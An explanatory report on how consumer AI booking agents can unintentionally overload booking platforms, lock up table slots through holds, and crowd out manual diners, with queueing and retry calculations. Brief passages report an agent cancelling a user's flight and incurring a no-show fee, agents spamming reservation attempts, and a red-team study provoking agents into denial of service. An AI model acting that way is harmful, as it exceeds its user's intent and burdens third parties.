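# Unintended disruption of booking services by AI agents

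## How booking systems work and how agents can disrupt them

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a user on websites, in apps or by phone. Agent providers, the companies that build and run these agents, advertise them for finding restaurant tables, arranging travel and scheduling appointments. A booking service has limited computing power, a limited number of slots and only a few people to answer the phone. An agent that works persistently for one customer can take up enough of these to slow the service for everybody else or shut them out, without its user or provider intending any harm. This harms third parties: the restaurant or clinic, its staff, the company that runs the booking system, and the customers who tried to book in the ordinary way.

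British restaurant operators were having difficulty with automated reservation requests by late November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026). The problems emerged around the time Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain. This timing is only weak evidence that Muse caused them, and a restaurant that gets an odd phone call or a burst of bookings may be unable to tell whose software is responsible. Most public evidence so far consists of complaints and single cases like these.

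### One booking, step by step

The review site Yelp publishes instructions for companies that want to offer restaurant reservations in their own apps. The instructions describe the whole booking sequence and list three parties: the diner, the partner company whose app the diner is using, and Yelp. Yelp is the platform, meaning the company that runs a booking system for many venues and customers. Resy and OpenTable are other platforms. The venue, whose tables are being booked, is a fourth party. The partner's software exchanges data with the platform through an application programming interface (API), a set of web addresses that return data for programs instead of pages for people.

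A booking starts with an availability search. The diner gives a date, time and party size, and the platform returns restaurants that have room. According to Yelp's *Endpoints*, the technical reference for the same service, the results also include free times up to half an hour before or after the one requested. A further request for a single restaurant generally returns openings from the day before the chosen date through two days after it. Searching doesn't reserve a table, so twenty people can look at the same opening, and each search uses a little of the platform's computing power.

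When a diner picks a time, the partner places a hold, which temporarily locks the slot while the diner completes the booking. Without a hold, the diner could lose the table while typing a phone number. Yelp's holds last five minutes, and anyone else who requests the same slot during that time can get an error and a suggestion to choose another time. Wix's *createHeldReservation*, a function for restaurant websites, holds a table for ten minutes. Travel companies also use holds. Expedia Group's *Hold and Resume* lets a traveller hold a hotel room with no immediate charge and no penalty for abandoning it. For tours and activities, Klook lets the booking software extend a hold.

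Every hold is a compromise between the customer who is checking out and others who may want the same seats. gomus' *Reservations*, written for developers who sell tickets, explains that nobody else should be able to book the seats during checkout, but that they must become available again if the customer abandons it. Holds work less well when more people start a checkout without finishing it. Since a hold is usually free, the main limit on abandoned checkouts is the effort it takes a person to start one.

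Many venues then ask for payment or for a card guarantee, which lets them charge a fee if the party doesn't turn up. The restaurant booking system Zenchef has a feature called *Countdown* that gives the guest ten minutes to enter card details and automatically cancels the reservation if they don't. Before Zenchef added it, a guest who was still looking for a card could lose the last table to someone faster. Yelp's partners cannot use its API to complete a booking that needs a card, so they have to send the diner to a Yelp web page.

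To confirm a booking, the partner sends the diner's name, phone number and email address along with the hold number. The time, date and party size must match the hold exactly, and if the hold has expired the booking can fail. If the booking succeeds, the platform returns a reservation number and a link for changes. If that reply gets lost, the partner's software may resend the request and book a second table. OpenTable therefore tells partners to attach a unique identifier to each request that creates or changes something, so that its system can recognise a repeat. Whether an agent that clicks through an ordinary web page has that protection depends on how the site's developers built the form.

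The last steps matter most at popular restaurants. When a diner cancels, the table becomes available again, often through a waiting list. Resy's version, Notify, lets diners register a restaurant, a party size and a preferred time. Diners get an alert in the app or by email if another party cancels, and can then try to claim the table. Resy (2021) warned users that an alert doesn't guarantee a table, because sought-after ones go quickly. This favors diners who react fastest. Resy presents the feature to restaurants as a way to fill seats that would otherwise stay empty.

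Diners can also race to book newly released tables. The Star's *Restaurant owners are fed up with reservation-hoarding bots* (2023) described the policy at Don Angie, an Italian-American restaurant in New York, where diners had to log on to Resy at 9am, seven days before the date they wanted. A fixed release time gives everyone the same chance in principle, but it also concentrates a day's demand into a few minutes.

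### What venues share

Restaurants usually don't own the computers behind their booking pages. Booking platforms serve many venues from the same servers and databases because pooling is cheaper. Software engineers call such a system multitenant, and each customer business is a tenant. Microsoft's *Noisy Neighbor antipattern* describes the drawback of sharing resources this way. When one tenant uses a disproportionate amount, performance suffers for the others. If several thousand people, or several hundred busy agents, all query one famous restaurant at 9am, someone trying to book a bistro on the same platform may find that the page will not load.

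The extent of this depends on the platform's design. Engineers can give each tenant a fixed share of capacity, or add servers when load rises. Failures can still have ordinary causes. ResDiary, a restaurant booking platform, traced one incident to a poorly performing query on its cache, which stores frequently needed data for fast access. During the daily traffic peak, the query filled the cache, which could not recover. ResDiary's engineers replaced the query with a more efficient one, set alerts to go off before customers notice the load, and rewrote the instructions for on-call staff.

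Agents had no part in that failure, but it is relevant because traffic was normal for the time of day. The failure therefore depended on how much work each request caused, as well as on the number of requests. An outsider sending requests to a booking site cannot tell which ones require a lot of work.

### What an agent does at each step

Three consumer agents stood out in 2026. Instinct works through messaging and can call restaurants on its own phone. Investors valued it at $10 billion in September (Constantin, 2026, *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants*). Muse, Meta's agent, is free to use, and Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026). Dots are OpenAI's agents for paying ChatGPT users, and the uses OpenAI announced include making travel arrangements and scheduling meetings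 (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*).

These agents have three ways to reach a venue. The first is to use its website as a person would, by loading pages, reading them and clicking. OpenAI already sold such an agent in mid-2025. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025) describes software that navigates websites, filters results and prompts the user to log in where necessary. An agent that works this way needs no agreement with the platform, and the platform may not notice that the visitor is a program.

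Access through the official API is more orderly. OpenTable reviews each applicant, signs a contract, and may limit how many requests a partner sends or how many users it serves. Its policy forbids any use that might, in OpenTable's judgment, overburden, impair or disrupt its network, and forbids partners from scraping its websites. Agents that bring in diners are good for a platform's business, provided the platform can control the load. OpenTable was the first restaurant partner for Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, and OpenTable's *Filling seats with smarter tech* gives the sample request "Book me a table for two at Beretta tonight at 7PM."

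AI agents can also book by telephone, even at venues that take no online bookings. Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, takes reservation calls himself from 11am each day. Faisal (2026), in *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*, reports that Strauss answered a call from a very realistic voice, noticed something slightly off, asked whether it was a bot, and learned that it was "an AI booking process". Faisal does not name the provider behind the call.

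An agent goes through the same steps as a person, whatever route it uses, but differs in how many requests it sends, how fast it reacts and how long it keeps going.

| Step | What a person usually does | What an agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Looks at a few restaurants and dates | Queries many restaurants, dates and party sizes, then repeats the queries |
| Hold | Fills in the form straight away | Keeps a slot on hold while it waits for the user's approval |
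| Card guarantee | Types in a card number | Uses stored card details, or waits for the user to supply them |
| Confirmation | Confirms one booking | Confirms one, or several if its instructions are loose or a reply goes missing |
| Cancellation | Cancels when plans change, or forgets | Cancels spare bookings, or leaves them if nothing prompts it to act |
| Waiting list | Reacts on seeing the alert | Reacts within seconds at any hour, or checks the page directly |

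The right-hand column describes what the software makes possible, but nobody has published figures on how often Muse, Instinct or Dots do each of these.

Still, the search step can generate many requests. Suppose a user wants dinner for two at any of ten restaurants on any evening in the next thirty days. With a system like Yelp's, where one request covers about four days, the agent needs eight requests per restaurant, or eighty in all. Few people would search this thoroughly, but an agent can do it easily, and if it finds no table, the natural next step is to repeat the search later. Repeatedly sending the same request is called polling, and agent providers advertise the underlying ability. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced the release of Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2, 2026, gives the example of an agent that watches for apartments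 across several websites, which is the same kind of task as watching for a restaurant table.

The hold step has a different weakness, which appears when an agent waits for its user's approval. A careful agent asks before spending its user's money, as most users would want. If the user is in a meeting, the table stays locked until the hold expires, and a customer who is ready to book sees it as taken. Making agents follow instructions better would not fix this, because the delay comes from caution on the user's behalf.

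### Denial of service without an attacker

Denial of service means that the intended users of a machine or network cannot use it. Textbook definitions nearly always describe an attack, a deliberate attempt to make a service unavailable, typically by flooding it with superfluous requests. In September 1996, in probably the first known case, an attack brought down the services of Panix, an early internet provider, for several days. In a distributed attack, the requests come from many machines at once, so blocking one source does not help. Much of the defensive technology also assumes an attack and tries to filter out illegitimate traffic from legitimate traffic.

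Engineers have known for decades that a service can fail in the same way without an attacker. Around 2000, a link on the technology news site Slashdot could make a small website unreachable by sending it several hundred to several thousand requests a minute, which people called the Slashdot effect. The more general name is flash crowd, from a 1973 novella by Larry Niven in which teleportation lets crowds appear anywhere at short notice. In March 2014 the satellite company DigitalGlobe asked the public to help search its images for a missing Malaysia Airlines jet, and the volunteers overwhelmed its servers. Phone lines can be overwhelmed too. After a 1981 pop song used a phone number as its refrain, subscribers with that number got hundreds of calls a day.

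Heavy traffic from ordinary users can look like an attack to a server. When Michael Jackson died in 2009, so many people searched for news that some sites displayed warnings that their queries resembled automated requests from a virus. Such cases are called unintended denial of service, which means the loss or serious slowing of a service for its other users because of activity that nobody meant to be harmful.

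Like the visitors in a flash crowd, agents make each request for a legitimate purpose, but they can keep going for longer. Interest in a news story fades within a day or so, and a person gives up after a few error pages, whereas an agent can repeat its request for as long as its provider pays for the computing. This makes it more like a runaway program, such as a well-intentioned web crawler that fetches pages faster than the site can serve them. A site can contact the single operator of a runaway crawler, but the load from a popular consumer agent may be the sum of reasonable requests from thousands of users.

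*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) calls this pattern agentic flooding and defines it as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents interacting with a service and substantially strains that service. The definition also fits restaurants well, but the paper is not evidence that agents are flooding them. It covers courts, benefit offices and public consultations, and nearly all its cases involve people who generate text with a language model and submit it by hand.

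An increase in searches counts as flooding only if agents drive it and it disrupts the service, for example by making other diners' searches time out. If a platform's searches double in a month because a television programme about a chef sent people there, the platform has a flash crowd. If agents drive the increase but spare servers handle the extra searches, the platform has a larger computing bill but no flooding. A complaint that "bots are everywhere" is usually evidence of at most one of these conditions.

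Schmitz and colleagues expect such surges for a reason that also applies to bookings: people make a request when they expect it to be worth the effort, so requests increase when less effort is needed. They cite an app for requesting municipal services in Boston, which led to a 33% increase in reports. At a sought-after restaurant, the effort of logging on at 9am or ringing until somebody picks up has always limited demand, unfairly favouring people with free mornings. An agent removes that effort for its user, but the number of tables stays the same. The extra demand causes strain because the service can handle only so much of it; as the paper also says, more demand is not harmful in itself.

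Schmitz and colleagues also distinguish quantitative flooding, meaning more requests, from qualitative flooding, meaning more complicated ones. For a restaurant, quantitative flooding would be more searches, holds or calls. In qualitative flooding, an agent might send a long message about allergies, seating and parking that a host has to read and answer, when a person would have written one line. A rate limit, which caps how many requests one client may send in a given time, does little about requests that are few but take a lot of work to answer.

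The definition leaves out the case where a single agent holds the last table on a Friday evening. The next customer can't book it, even though there is no surge.

### Three kinds of disruption

The resource an agent uses up determines how the harm spreads and what could relieve it. When requests overload the platform's computers, pages slow down or fail for everyone, including customers of venues that no agent has approached. The platform can pay for more capacity, and recovery may take minutes once the load drops. Resy gave constant refreshing by agents as its reason for starting to ban bots and suspend accounts.

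Agents can also use up the available slots, and a restaurant cannot add a table for Friday at 8pm. The website may run perfectly while agents have locked or booked every slot for users who will never turn up. Security specialists call this "denial of inventory" when it is deliberate. Other diners lose the chance to book those slots, and the venue loses business if the slots come free too late for anyone to use them.

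The third resource is staff time. While a host is on the phone to an agent, they cannot greet guests at the door, and callers with real questions get the engaged tone. Small venues are the most exposed because they may have only one line and one person to answer it. Protecting one resource can also strain another. Faisal reports that some British restaurateurs have responded to booking bots by returning to telephone bookings, which protects their online slots only as long as agents do not phone.

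Scalpers use bots to capture reservations and sell them, so the disruption they cause is intended, although its effects can look the same to a diner. By 2023, tables at Don Angie rarely seemed to open up for people who followed the official procedure, and owners of several other hard-to-book New York restaurants told The Star that bots had caused them problems too. Scalpers profit from the shortage they create, whereas a person who asks Muse for a table wants to eat dinner and gains nothing if others go without. Server logs record the timing and volume of requests but not the motive, so a platform that sees a page refreshed every few seconds may be unable to tell a scalper's script from a diner's agent. Using a consumer agent to capture reservations for resale is also scalping.

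Errors that hurt only the agent's own user are also a separate problem. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) reported that Instinct had cancelled a user's flight in the middle of a query and incurred a $200 no-show fee at a restaurant. The cancelled flight is a matter between the user and the provider. The no-show is harder to classify because it left a table empty. It hurt only the user if the fee covered the restaurant's lost sales and no other diners were turned away that evening. Otherwise, it also hurt third parties and counts as a wasted slot too.

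## How repeated checking overloads a service

### The Resy suspension

JC Bahr-de Stefano, a venture capital investor, used an AI tool to watch Resy for a free table at 4 Charles Prime Rib, a popular New York restaurant. At one point the tool was sending about 200 requests an hour. Resy judged this abnormal and temporarily suspended his account. These details come from 曾's *AI開始替消費者搶餐廳訂位 餐飲業者得先整理自己的訂位流程* (2026), a Taiwanese article that retells the American story while promoting a booking product, so the figure of 200 is second-hand.

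Other accounts differ on the details. Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, dates the incident to August, calls it a ban, and writes that the agent looked for a table "hundreds of times every hour of the day". At 200 an hour, that would be 4,800 requests a day, whereas 曾 gives the rate only for one point in time. Direct Message News, citing Business Insider, names the agent as Instinct and says it spammed Resy with reservation attempts, which, unlike searches, can lock tables. Most likely, Resy suspended the account in August 2026 after Instinct sent about 200 requests in its busiest hour, but little reporting supports either the agent's name or the rate.

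None of these descriptions mentions slower service for other diners. The suspension shows only that Resy found one account's behavior unacceptable, not that the account overloaded the service. Resy tells restaurants that its platform monitors for misuse and that it deactivates accounts that violate its terms of service. The suspension is consistent with that policy, but it is unclear whether the rate of requests, their regularity or something else triggered it.

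eBay reacted in a similar way to another Instinct user in early October. According to Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026), more than 20 new listings appeared suspiciously quickly on the account of Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer who was trying out the agent. eBay removed them, reset his password and locked the account, because it thought an intruder had got in. Twenty listings are no burden for a company of eBay's size. Platforms have alarms for accounts that act faster than a person would, and an agent can trip one long before it slows anything down.

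### From one agent to a full queue

Repeated checking can overload a booking site when many agents do it at once. A single agent making 200 requests an hour sends one every 18 seconds. A person with a browser could keep that up for a few minutes, and almost any booking site can handle it.

Suppose a small booking site can answer 20 requests a second and gets 10 a second from people. One agent checking every 18 seconds adds about 0.06 requests a second, or 0.3% of what the site can handle. But 180 such agents add 10 a second, which brings the site to capacity. In a list of the site's heaviest users, each would account for only a small fraction of the load.

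Pages begin to load slowly well before that point because requests arrive unevenly. Sometimes three come in the same tenth of a second and two of them have to wait. A site with plenty of spare capacity clears them almost at once, but a busy site is often still working through one bunch when the next arrives.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a formula for the average delay. Call the service rate m, meaning the number of requests the site can answer per second, and the arrival rate a. The mean time from sending a request to getting the answer, in seconds, is

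W = 1/(m - a)

The formula follows from two observations. On average, L requests are ahead of a new one, and the site takes 1/m seconds to handle each of them and the new request, so W = (L + 1)/m. L also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a request stays, so L = aW. Substituting aW for L in the first equation and solving for W gives the formula.

When only people use the small site, the mean time W is 1/(20 - 10), or 0.1 seconds. Adding 150 agents raises the arrival rate from 10 to about 18.3 per second and the mean time to 0.6 seconds.

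| Agents checking every 18 seconds | Requests per second | Share of capacity in use | Mean time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 50% | 0.1 seconds |
| 90 | 15.0 | 75% | 0.2 seconds |
| 150 | 18.3 | 92% | 0.6 seconds |
| 170 | 19.4 | 97% | 1.8 seconds |
| 179 | 19.9 | 99.7% | 18 seconds |

The first 90 agents add a tenth of a second, which no diner would notice, but the last nine in the table add sixteen seconds. Operators who monitor only the average response time therefore get little warning, and may conclude from months of growth without noticeable delays that agent traffic is harmless.

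Under the same assumptions, about one request in twenty takes more than three times as long as the average, so with 150 agents some diners wait nearly two seconds for each page. A booking needs several requests in a row (a search, a hold, a confirmation), and the delays add up while other people try to book the same table.

The formula assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, that the work per request varies randomly around its average, and that one server handles requests in order of arrival. It also assumes that nobody gives up, that the queue can grow without limit, and that the arrival rate stays constant long enough for the queue to settle. Close to capacity, settling can take hours, so a short burst would not produce the 18 seconds in the last row. At or above capacity, there is no steady average, and the backlog grows by a - m requests every second.

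Real sites break all of these assumptions to some degree. Agents that check at fixed intervals, with scattered starting times, arrive more evenly than assumed, which makes delays somewhat shorter. Several servers working in parallel have shorter queues at moderate load, but those queues still grow steeply near capacity. The exact figures in the table matter less than the overall pattern, in which delays change little over a wide range of loads and then rise very steeply.

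With more capacity, a service can handle more requests before response times rise steeply. If the small site doubled its service rate to 40 requests a second, the mean response time with 150 agents would fall below 0.05 seconds.

A large platform needs far more agents to reach the same point. Suppose one can answer 2,000 requests a second and gets 1,000 from people. It would take 18,000 agents, each checking every 18 seconds, to use up the rest. Gazetteer SF reports that millions of people already use agents, and 18,000 is only 1.8% of one million. But those agents would all have to check the same platform at the same time, at a rate that got at least one account suspended. The capacity here is illustrative, and Resy and OpenTable's real capacities may be much higher. Steady polling could in principle overload a large platform, but at these rates it would take a lot of unusually persistent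 agents.

### Bunched and expensive requests

Far fewer agents can overload a service if they all act at the same moment, and restaurants announce when they will release tables. Luckoff, in *As new Illinois law looms on third party restaurant reservation platforms*, describes a diner who set an alarm for 9am, 21 days ahead, to log on to Resy. People type and click at different speeds, which spreads their requests over a few seconds, but software can be more exact. *Restaurant Reservations*, the documentation for a booking tool that agents can operate, describes a "snipe" job, which schedules a booking attempt for the exact moment a restaurant releases its tables. The documentation's example is a table for four on Resy. By default, the user must confirm the command, and the job then runs at the release time even if the host computer is asleep.

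A snipe can reduce the total number of requests, since one well-timed attempt may replace hours of polling, but it can still be worse for the server. On the small site with 90 polling agents, 15 requests arrive each second and the server can answer 20. If 300 other agents each send a single request at the moment of release, someone who logs on just after them waits 15 seconds while the server works through the queue. Because the polling continues, the server can clear only five requests of the backlog each second, so it needs a minute to catch up. Averaged over an hour, the 300 requests come to one every 12 seconds, so they would barely show in an hourly traffic report.

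In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, San Francisco writer Barmann (2026) recalls trying to book through OpenTable when Julius' Castle released its tables at noon on Monday, November 9, 2026. Every attempt returned an error saying the table was no longer available, and within about 90 seconds a month of reservations had gone. Barmann finds it hard to believe that people did all of this by clicking and typing but offers no proof, and several hundred people with alarms set might do the same.

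Even if bots took those tables, the episode is poor evidence of an overload, because OpenTable's site kept working and showed errors when someone else had taken a slot first. Those errors still create work for the server. A diner who loses one slot tries the next, so five failed attempts may mean five searches and five rejected holds with no booking. Platforms track this waste with the look-to-book ratio, the number of availability searches they answer for each completed booking.

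Requests also differ in how much work they cause. The photos and menu on a restaurant's page are the same for every visitor, so a server can send out a stored copy. Free tables change whenever anyone books or cancels, so the server has to look them up each time or risk offering diners a table that has already gone. If an agent's search takes four times as much work as an average request, 45 agents, rather than 180, are enough to use up the small site's spare capacity. ResDiary's cache failure, described above, came from a single inefficient query during ordinary traffic, so the amount of work per request can determine whether a site stays up.

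The "200 requests an hour" in the Resy case is hard to interpret because the accounts do not define a request. If the agent reloaded one page, it did so every 18 seconds. If it searched a month of dates on a system like Yelp's, at eight requests per restaurant, it completed one restaurant check every two minutes and 24 seconds. An agent that works through a browser can also set off several requests each time it loads a page. A platform would need to know which of these happened to estimate how many such agents it can serve.

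### How retries multiply the load

An agent that polls learns from a successful request that no table is available, then asks again later. A retry instead resends a request that failed or got no answer in time. Retries are sensible when failures are rare and random, as when a connection drops briefly, but resending a request that failed because the server is overloaded adds to the overload.

The size of the effect depends on the failure probability p and the maximum number of retries k. Every request causes one first attempt. With probability p this fails and causes a second, with probability p² the second fails as well and causes a third, and so on. The average number of attempts per request is

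1 + p + p² + ... + p^k = (1 - p^(k+1))/(1 - p)

If half of all attempts fail and the software retries up to three times, each original request turns into an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 requests. The small site with 90 agents would then receive 28 requests a second instead of 15, and it can answer only 20. At a failure rate of 10% the multiplier is 1.11, so retries look harmless in normal operation. At 90% it is 3.44, and when every attempt fails it reaches 4, the original attempt plus three retries.

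During an overload, failures cause more attempts, which make further failures more likely. The formula leaves this out because it treats p as fixed and each failure as independent of the last. Using the current failure rate in the formula will therefore underestimate the load a few seconds later.

Several layers of software may also retry a failed request without coordinating. The program that fetches pages for an agent might make up to four attempts before it reports an error. If the agent then repeats the whole step up to three more times, one search can turn into 16 attempts. A third layer with the same setting, such as one inside the platform's own system, would make it 64. These worst cases assume that every attempt fails, which is roughly what happens during an outage.

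People also retry, by pressing the reload button, but at irregular intervals. Programs that fail at the same moment and each wait five seconds will retry together, so the server gets a second burst about as large as the first. Engineers counter this with back-off, which makes a program wait longer after each failure, and with rate limits on each client.

### Why overload can outlast its cause

Retries may prevent a site from recovering when traffic returns to normal. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) named this problem metastable failure. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic, pushes a system into a bad state, and feedback within the system keeps it there after the trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2022) used public incident reports to describe 22 such failures at 11 organisations.

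The burst at the small site shows how this can happen. The site gets 15 new requests a second and can answer 20. Suppose every client, whether a person's browser or an agent, resends a request after five seconds without an answer, up to three times. This hardly matters on a normal day, because the mean response time is 0.2 seconds.

On release, 300 extra requests arrive at once. The server answers 100 of them in the first five seconds. The other 200 reach their five-second time limit and their clients resend them, but the old copies are still in the queue. The server cannot detect that those copies have been abandoned, so it spends the next ten seconds answering them. Meanwhile, requests from ordinary diners further back in the queue also pass the five-second limit, and their clients resend them too.

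From then on the server is always working on requests that have already expired. Every new request fails four times, so 15 new requests a second become 60 attempts. The queue grows by 40 a second, even though the 300 agents that started the backlog used up their retries within about twenty seconds. Without the retry rule, the backlog would have cleared in a minute.

Even if the platform blocked the 90 remaining agents, which were polling in the background, the server would stay overloaded. People would still send 10 new requests a second, and retries would raise that to 40, twice what the server can handle. The site would recover by itself only if new requests fell below five a second, half the load it handled easily before any agent appeared.

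The server can catch up if it discards expired requests instead of answering them, because it can then serve 20 live requests a second while 15 new ones arrive. Many well-run platforms do something like this, and real queues have a maximum length, so the example is closer to a badly configured site than to a typical one. The example also assumes that people reload as persistently as programs do.

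An overload can be hard to diagnose because one group of users can trigger it and another can sustain it. An engineer who looks at the logs ten minutes after the release will see ordinary diners retrying, and the agents that sent the initial burst may have left. Bronson and Huang's papers concern computer systems in general and predate consumer booking agents, and no public report attributes an outage of this kind at a restaurant platform to agents. But the conditions for one are common, since a fixed release time provides the trigger and standard retry settings can keep the overload going.

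### Why an agent keeps checking

An agent trying to book a table can't finish its task until one is free, so it has a reason to keep checking. The site's replies don't show how each check affects anyone else. If a page loads slowly, the agent can't easily tell whether the server is overloaded or the connection is poor, and trying again is a reasonable way to finish the task in either case.

Almost all of the delay from an additional request falls on others. On the quiet site, by the queueing formula's estimate, one more request delays the other requests by a combined 0.1 seconds. With 150 agents already polling, the combined delay is 6.6 seconds, more than half of which falls on people. The agent that sent the request waits 0.6 seconds on average, and its user, who is probably doing something else, doesn't wait at all.

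Jackson points out that a diner would probably need a premium AI subscription to check as often as the agent in the Resy case, which might limit how many people do it. But subscribers who pay a fixed price save nothing by checking less often, and once an agent has written a small script to do the checking, the language model does not need to run for each check.

Competition pushes the rate up further. An agent that checks every 18 seconds notices a cancelled table on average nine seconds after it appears. If two agents check for the same table this often, each has an even chance of seeing it first. If one switches to checking every nine seconds, its chance rises to 75%. The other user's best response is to do the same, which returns both chances to 50% but doubles the number of requests to the site. Neither diner gains from this, but a user who slows down alone will lose most tables to users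 with faster agents.

Experiments on loosely supervised agents give some evidence of how they use resources in practice. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, memory, messaging and a scheduler. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, which ran around the clock, with 20 gigabytes of storage and unrestricted command-line access. The agents also had email accounts and could talk to people, and in some cases to each other, on the chat service Discord.

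Twenty researchers then spent two weeks interacting with these agents, and the team encouraged them to break the systems. Their methods included impersonation, social engineering and resource exhaustion. The paper presents eleven case studies, including one on denial of service and another on agents that wasted resources in a loop. A tester provoked the denial of service, so it is not an example of an agent overloading a service while doing a legitimate task. The agents also worked in an isolated laboratory environment, with no restaurant platform or diners.

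The case study therefore shows that such agents can be led into using up a shared resource, but not how often this happens. Shapira and colleagues chose their method to discover unknown weaknesses, and a single example is enough to show that a weakness exists. Measuring a rate would require observing many ordinary tasks in which nobody was trying to cause trouble.

Their notes on scheduling are more relevant to booking. OpenClaw lets an agent act without a new message from its owner in two ways. A "heartbeat" wakes it every 30 minutes by default to go through a checklist, and a "cron job" runs a task at a set time. An agent could use either to search for a table. But the agents rarely used them on their own initiative, and tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. This was partly because bugs in the scheduler often stopped tasks from starting,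 but the pattern continued after the team installed a newer version in February.

These agents checked repeatedly only because someone had set them up to do so. Products released since then make that much easier, and the user may never see or choose the interval between checks, in which case the provider's default matters a great deal. An agent that checked once at each of OpenClaw's half-hourly heartbeats would send 48 requests a day, a hundredth of the daily total at 200 requests an hour. But it would notice a cancelled table 15 minutes late on average, and at a restaurant like 4 Charles Prime Rib the table would probably be gone by then.

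## How agents use up scarce slots

A booking site can answer every request in a tenth of a second and still have no tables to offer. AI agents can make tables unavailable to customers while generating too little traffic for an engineer watching the servers to notice.

### Abandoned holds

Suppose a restaurant has 40 slots on a Friday evening, and its booking page holds a slot for ten minutes once somebody starts a checkout. In a busy hour, 60 of these holds lapse because nobody finishes the booking. The average number of slots on hold equals the number of holds per hour multiplied by the length of each in hours. This is the relation L = aW again, with locked slots in place of waiting requests:

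60 × 1/6 = 10

Abandoned checkouts therefore keep ten slots locked on average, a quarter of the evening's slots. They put almost no load on the servers. The small booking site in the overload example can answer 72,000 requests an hour, and 60 holds use less than 0.1% of that capacity.

The ten locked slots change from minute to minute, so a customer who keeps reloading the page may eventually get one, but most people probably see that 8pm is full and go elsewhere. The damage is worse if the holds cluster at popular times. If only ten of the 40 slots fall between 7pm and 8:30pm and agents hold those, the page can show 30 free slots but none when most people want to eat.

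The length of each hold matters as much as the number of holds. The same 60 lapses would lock five slots with five-minute holds like Yelp's, and 30 with half-hour holds. But a shorter hold gives a careful agent less time to get its user's approval and a person less time to find a bank card.

When a restaurant has only one table left, a few holds are enough to make it look full. Suppose each hold lasts ten minutes and, on average, another agent places a new hold five minutes after the last one expires. The table is then on hold for ten minutes in every fifteen, so two out of three customers who check at a random time see a full restaurant, even though nobody has booked the table. If this continues until dinner, the table goes unused.

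Sixty lapsed holds in an hour could come from sixty agents that each wait too long for their users to answer, or from ten agents that each keep renewing the same hold for the whole hour because a user can't decide. People abandon checkouts too, so agents are responsible only for the increase in lapses. No public figures compare how often agents and people fail to finish a booking.

### Deliberate denial of inventory at airlines

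The best-documented cases of this mechanism come from airlines, and all of them were deliberate. *When Features Gets Exploited*, by Chiapponi, Fontana and colleagues, defines denial of inventory as repeatedly adding items to a cart or reserving services without completing the purchase, which depletes the stock and keeps genuine customers from buying. The airline industry calls this seat spinning. The researchers work at Amadeus, which manages flight reservation sites for airlines, and at two French research schools, EURECOM and Télécom SudParis.

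On the airline sites in one study, a passenger who selects a seat has between 30 minutes and several hours to pay. In May 2022, attackers used this hold to block seats on a single flight, making a new reservation as soon as the hold on the previous one expired. Most of the airline's bookings in an average week were for one or two people, but the share for six people rose sharply in the week of the attack, even though the attack targeted only one of the airline's hundreds of weekly flights.

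Amadeus responded by capping bookings at four passengers, and the attackers switched to groups of four. Amadeus then blocked requests by fingerprint, the combination of browser and device details that a website can read from a visitor. The attackers changed these details too, after 5.3 hours on average, and did not stop until two days before departure. The paper concludes from this quick adjustment that the bots probably used artificial intelligence. This is weak evidence, since a person editing a script could also keep up with a new rule every five hours.

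An attack like this needs few requests. To block 60 seats with half-hour holds and six passengers per booking, an attacker needs ten bookings renewed twice an hour. This takes 20 requests an hour, a tenth of the rate reported in the Resy suspension. Capping bookings at four passengers raises the attacker's rate only to 30 requests an hour. Chiapponi and colleagues accordingly find that counting the requests in a visitor's session is a poor way to detect seat spinning.

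Repeated names revealed two later attacks. In October 2024, reservations on a second airline listed the same first passenger with a different birthdate each time. In December 2024, somebody held seats on a third airline under the same set of names, in varying order and sometimes misspelled. The researchers concluded that a person had typed these names by hand, most likely to secure particular seats on an upcoming flight.

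The study shows that free holds and immediate renewal are enough to keep a flight closed to other buyers. It does not report how many seats the airlines failed to sell. It also contains no case of a consumer agent causing the problem by accident, but an agent told to keep a flight available until the user's partner replies might renew a hold in the same way. The airline would see a similar pattern, though probably with one real name and no attempt to hide.

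### The race at release time

Agents can also shut people out by completing bookings. Suppose a restaurant releases 20 tables at 9am and 220 diners each want one. If they all click by hand at about the same speed, each has a 9.1% chance of getting a table. The table below shows what happens as diners switch to agents, assuming the agents are equally fast and all faster than any person.

| Diners using an agent | Chance with an agent | Chance by hand |
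|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 100% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 100% | 0% |
| 110 | 18.2% | 0% |
| 220 | 9.1% | – |

A diner without an agent improves their chance of a table by getting one, however many others have already done so. The first to switch goes from a 9.1% chance to certainty. Once 20 have switched, the other 200 cannot get a table by hand, and the next to switch goes from no chance to 95%. When all 220 have an agent, each has a 9.1% chance again. The restaurant still seats 20 parties, but the diners are now paying for 220 agents.

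Diners as a group gain no tables from this, but they may gain time, because an agent's user doesn't need to set an alarm for 9am. *Born to wait?* (Huang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) reports laboratory experiments in which people could either queue in a booking system or do productive work, and concludes that time spent queuing can be a significant loss. If the time saved is worth more than the subscription, the 220 diners are better off with agents than with alarms. But this benefit doesn't depend on the agents' speed, and a booking system that ignored speed could also provide it.

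### Reports from San Francisco and New York

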